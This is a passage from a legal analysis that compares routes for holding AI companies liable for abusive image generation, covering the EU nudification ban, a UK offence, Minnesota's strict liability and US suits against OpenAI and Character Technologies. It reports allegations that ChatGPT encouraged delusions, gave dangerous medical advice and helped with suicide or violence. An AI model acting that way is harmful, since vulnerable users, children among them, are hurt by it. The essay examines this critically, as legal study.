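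That second test resembles negligence. A result is reproducible if, for example, someone posts a prompt that makes an image editor produce a nude every time, but not if the editor produces one after a hundred failed attempts and nobody can make it happen again. When the result is reproducible, the provider is safe only if its safeguards were reasonable and it fixed the problem once people reported it. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as possible safeguards.

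Grok's photo editor would probably have failed this test in January 2026, since users could get a sexualised edit just by asking for one and xAI had some warning. If the ban had applied then, a regulator could have enforced it without deciding whether xAI had acted on purpose, out of indifference or in haste.

"Reasonable" is harder to define when anyone can download a model and remove its filter. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so companies must obey the ban before the guidelines are final. The digital-rights network EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban and bypassed the Act's own procedure for adding prohibitions. Writing for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann supported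 the ban in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) because existing rules mainly address how non-consensual sexual images spread after someone has made them. Both points are fair, and the haste matters more because the law depends so heavily on the word "reasonable".

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €700 million.

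### The British offence of making abuse-image generators

Britain took a narrower approach, using the criminal law. In February 2025 the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. A new British offence covers only conduct from the day it comes into force, which can be months after Parliament passes the Act.

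English law has used similar words since the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which treats an object as an offensive weapon if someone made or adapted it for causing injury, or if the person carrying it intends to use it that way. In *R v Simpson* (1983), the Court of Appeal held that a flick knife is made for causing injury. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove what its owner planned to do with it, though they would for a kitchen knife, which is made for cooking.

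The words "made or adapted" bring back the design inference for AI tools, because a court has to decide what the tool is for. It would look at the training data, the default settings, the file name and how people advertised the tool. If someone fine-tunes a general image model on a folder of abuse images, the result has hardly any innocent explanation. The design is then very strong evidence, and the person's private messages add little to it.

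Training data is much weaker evidence of intent when nobody chose it individually. LAION-5B is a public list of more than five billion images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel, a researcher at Stanford, reported in 2023 that it included more than a thousand confirmed images of child abuse. Their presence was a serious failure, but it doesn't show that anyone made Stable Diffusion to produce abuse images, because software had collected the links from the web automatically.

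"Adapted" may also exclude a general model that someone misuses. In *R v Formosa* (1990), a man filled a washing-up liquid bottle with acid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a weapon "designed or adapted" to discharge a noxious liquid, because the bottle had not changed. By analogy, someone who types an abusive request into an unaltered model has not adapted it, though he may commit another offence by making the picture. A saved set of instructions that reliably makes a general model produce abuse images is a harder case, because the user now has something that works as an abuse tool even though the model's weights are unchanged.

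### Defective designs and false safety claims

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

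These suits can succeed without proof that OpenAI wanted a child to come to harm. The allegation about safety falls under consumer-protection law, where the usual question is whether a company's claim was likely to mislead ordinary customers about something important to them. An honest mistake can be enough. The exact wording matters because US courts tend to dismiss vague boasts as "puffery", which no sensible customer relies on. "Industry-leading" may be puffery, but a statement that ChatGPT never discusses methods of suicide with users under 18 would be a claim of fact, which investigators could test with a few hundred conversations.

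The chatbot's alleged behaviour also raises the separate question of whether its design was defective. Under a test that many US courts use, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A plaintiff might propose that ChatGPT end any conversation in which a user mentions suicide. OpenAI could answer that this would abandon people who are asking for help. The plaintiff might do better to propose that ChatGPT continue the conversation, refuse to discuss suicide methods and direct the user to a crisis line. She must also prove that the lack of whichever alternative she proposes caused the injury, which can be very difficult after a suicide.

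Product liability law developed around cars and machinery, so courts first have to accept that a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother whose son had died by suicide sued over the design of a companion chatbot, and a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed. The judge distinguished defects in the app from the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction is hard to maintain for a system whose main function is to produce sentences.

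Even when a violation doesn't depend on the company's state of mind, the penalty often does. A company's internal tests can prove both that a safety claim was false and that the company knew it, which may justify a larger fine or punitive damages. In Oregon, one of the two states suing over Grok, a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the law, so a careless violation can count as wilful even if nobody intended a wrong.

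### The routes compared

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Risk to lawful tools | Most severe result | What a finding means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiding a crime | Help given with intent that the crime succeed | Low | Prison | The company wanted the crime to succeed, or joined in knowingly |
| Minnesota | That the service let someone make a banned picture | High | $500,000 per use, plus damages | Nothing about what the company wanted |
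| EU | Intended purpose, or foreseeable and reproducible output without reasonable safeguards | Moderate | €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover | It offered a tool for abuse, or took too little care |
| UK | That the tool was made or adapted for abuse images | Low | Five years in prison | The tool was for abuse |
| Design defect | A reasonable safer design, and harm from its absence | Moderate | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages | The design was unreasonable |
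| Consumer protection | A misleading claim that mattered to customers | Low, since a company can correct what it says | Fines and court orders | It misled customers, perhaps by mistake |

The British offence is closer to aiding than to Minnesota's ban, and its penalty fits what prosecutors have to prove. Minnesota's ban is the easiest to prove, yet it carries a very large penalty. Suppose a photo-editing service handles 100 million edits a month and its filters miss 100 banned pictures, while a new nudification site sells 100 pictures to its first customers. Each company faces a maximum penalty of $50 million. A judge could fine the careful company far less, but only by considering its state of mind or its safeguards.

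Easy proof doesn't guarantee enforcement either. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU a day after the European ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban. But when a site advertises nudification, its purpose is already clear, so proving intent was never the main obstacle to stopping it. Authorities have to find the operators, who may be abroad, or get hosting and payment companies to cut them off.

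### Whether to require intent

A teenager whose classmates pass round a fake nude of her is hurt just as badly whether the company behind the tool wanted the picture made, ignored the problem or overlooked it. The company can do a great deal to prevent this and she can do almost nothing. If she has to prove intent, she needs evidence from the company's files, which she can't see until she has got through the first stages of an expensive lawsuit. A rule that doesn't require intent also means a company gains nothing by avoiding finding out how its tool is used, because ignorance is no defence.

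On the other hand, a company that faces ruinous fines however careful it is may have no safe choice but to withdraw the feature. xAI can afford to build a separate version for Minnesota, but the sportswear shop probably can't. Strict liability also gives a company less credit for care, since one whose filter stops 99.99 per cent of abuse is still liable for the rest. People reasonably treat a company that sets out to profit from abuse as worse than one whose filter failed. If the law puts both in the same category, customers, investors and later courts lose a useful distinction.

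Strict liability is easiest to defend for a feature with hardly any lawful use, such as a button marked "remove clothes" that works on any photograph. Banning such a feature sacrifices little, and arguments about the maker's intentions mostly cause delay. For a general image editor, the European test of reasonable safeguards is fairer because a company can meet it without removing the editor. However, regulators will need technical experts to apply it.

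A finding of strict liability should barely change our estimate of what a large general provider intended. With enough users, some banned pictures will get past almost any filter, so an honest provider and a malicious one would both eventually break Minnesota's law. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. How the provider responds to the finding is better evidence of intent, as it is after any other notice of misuse.
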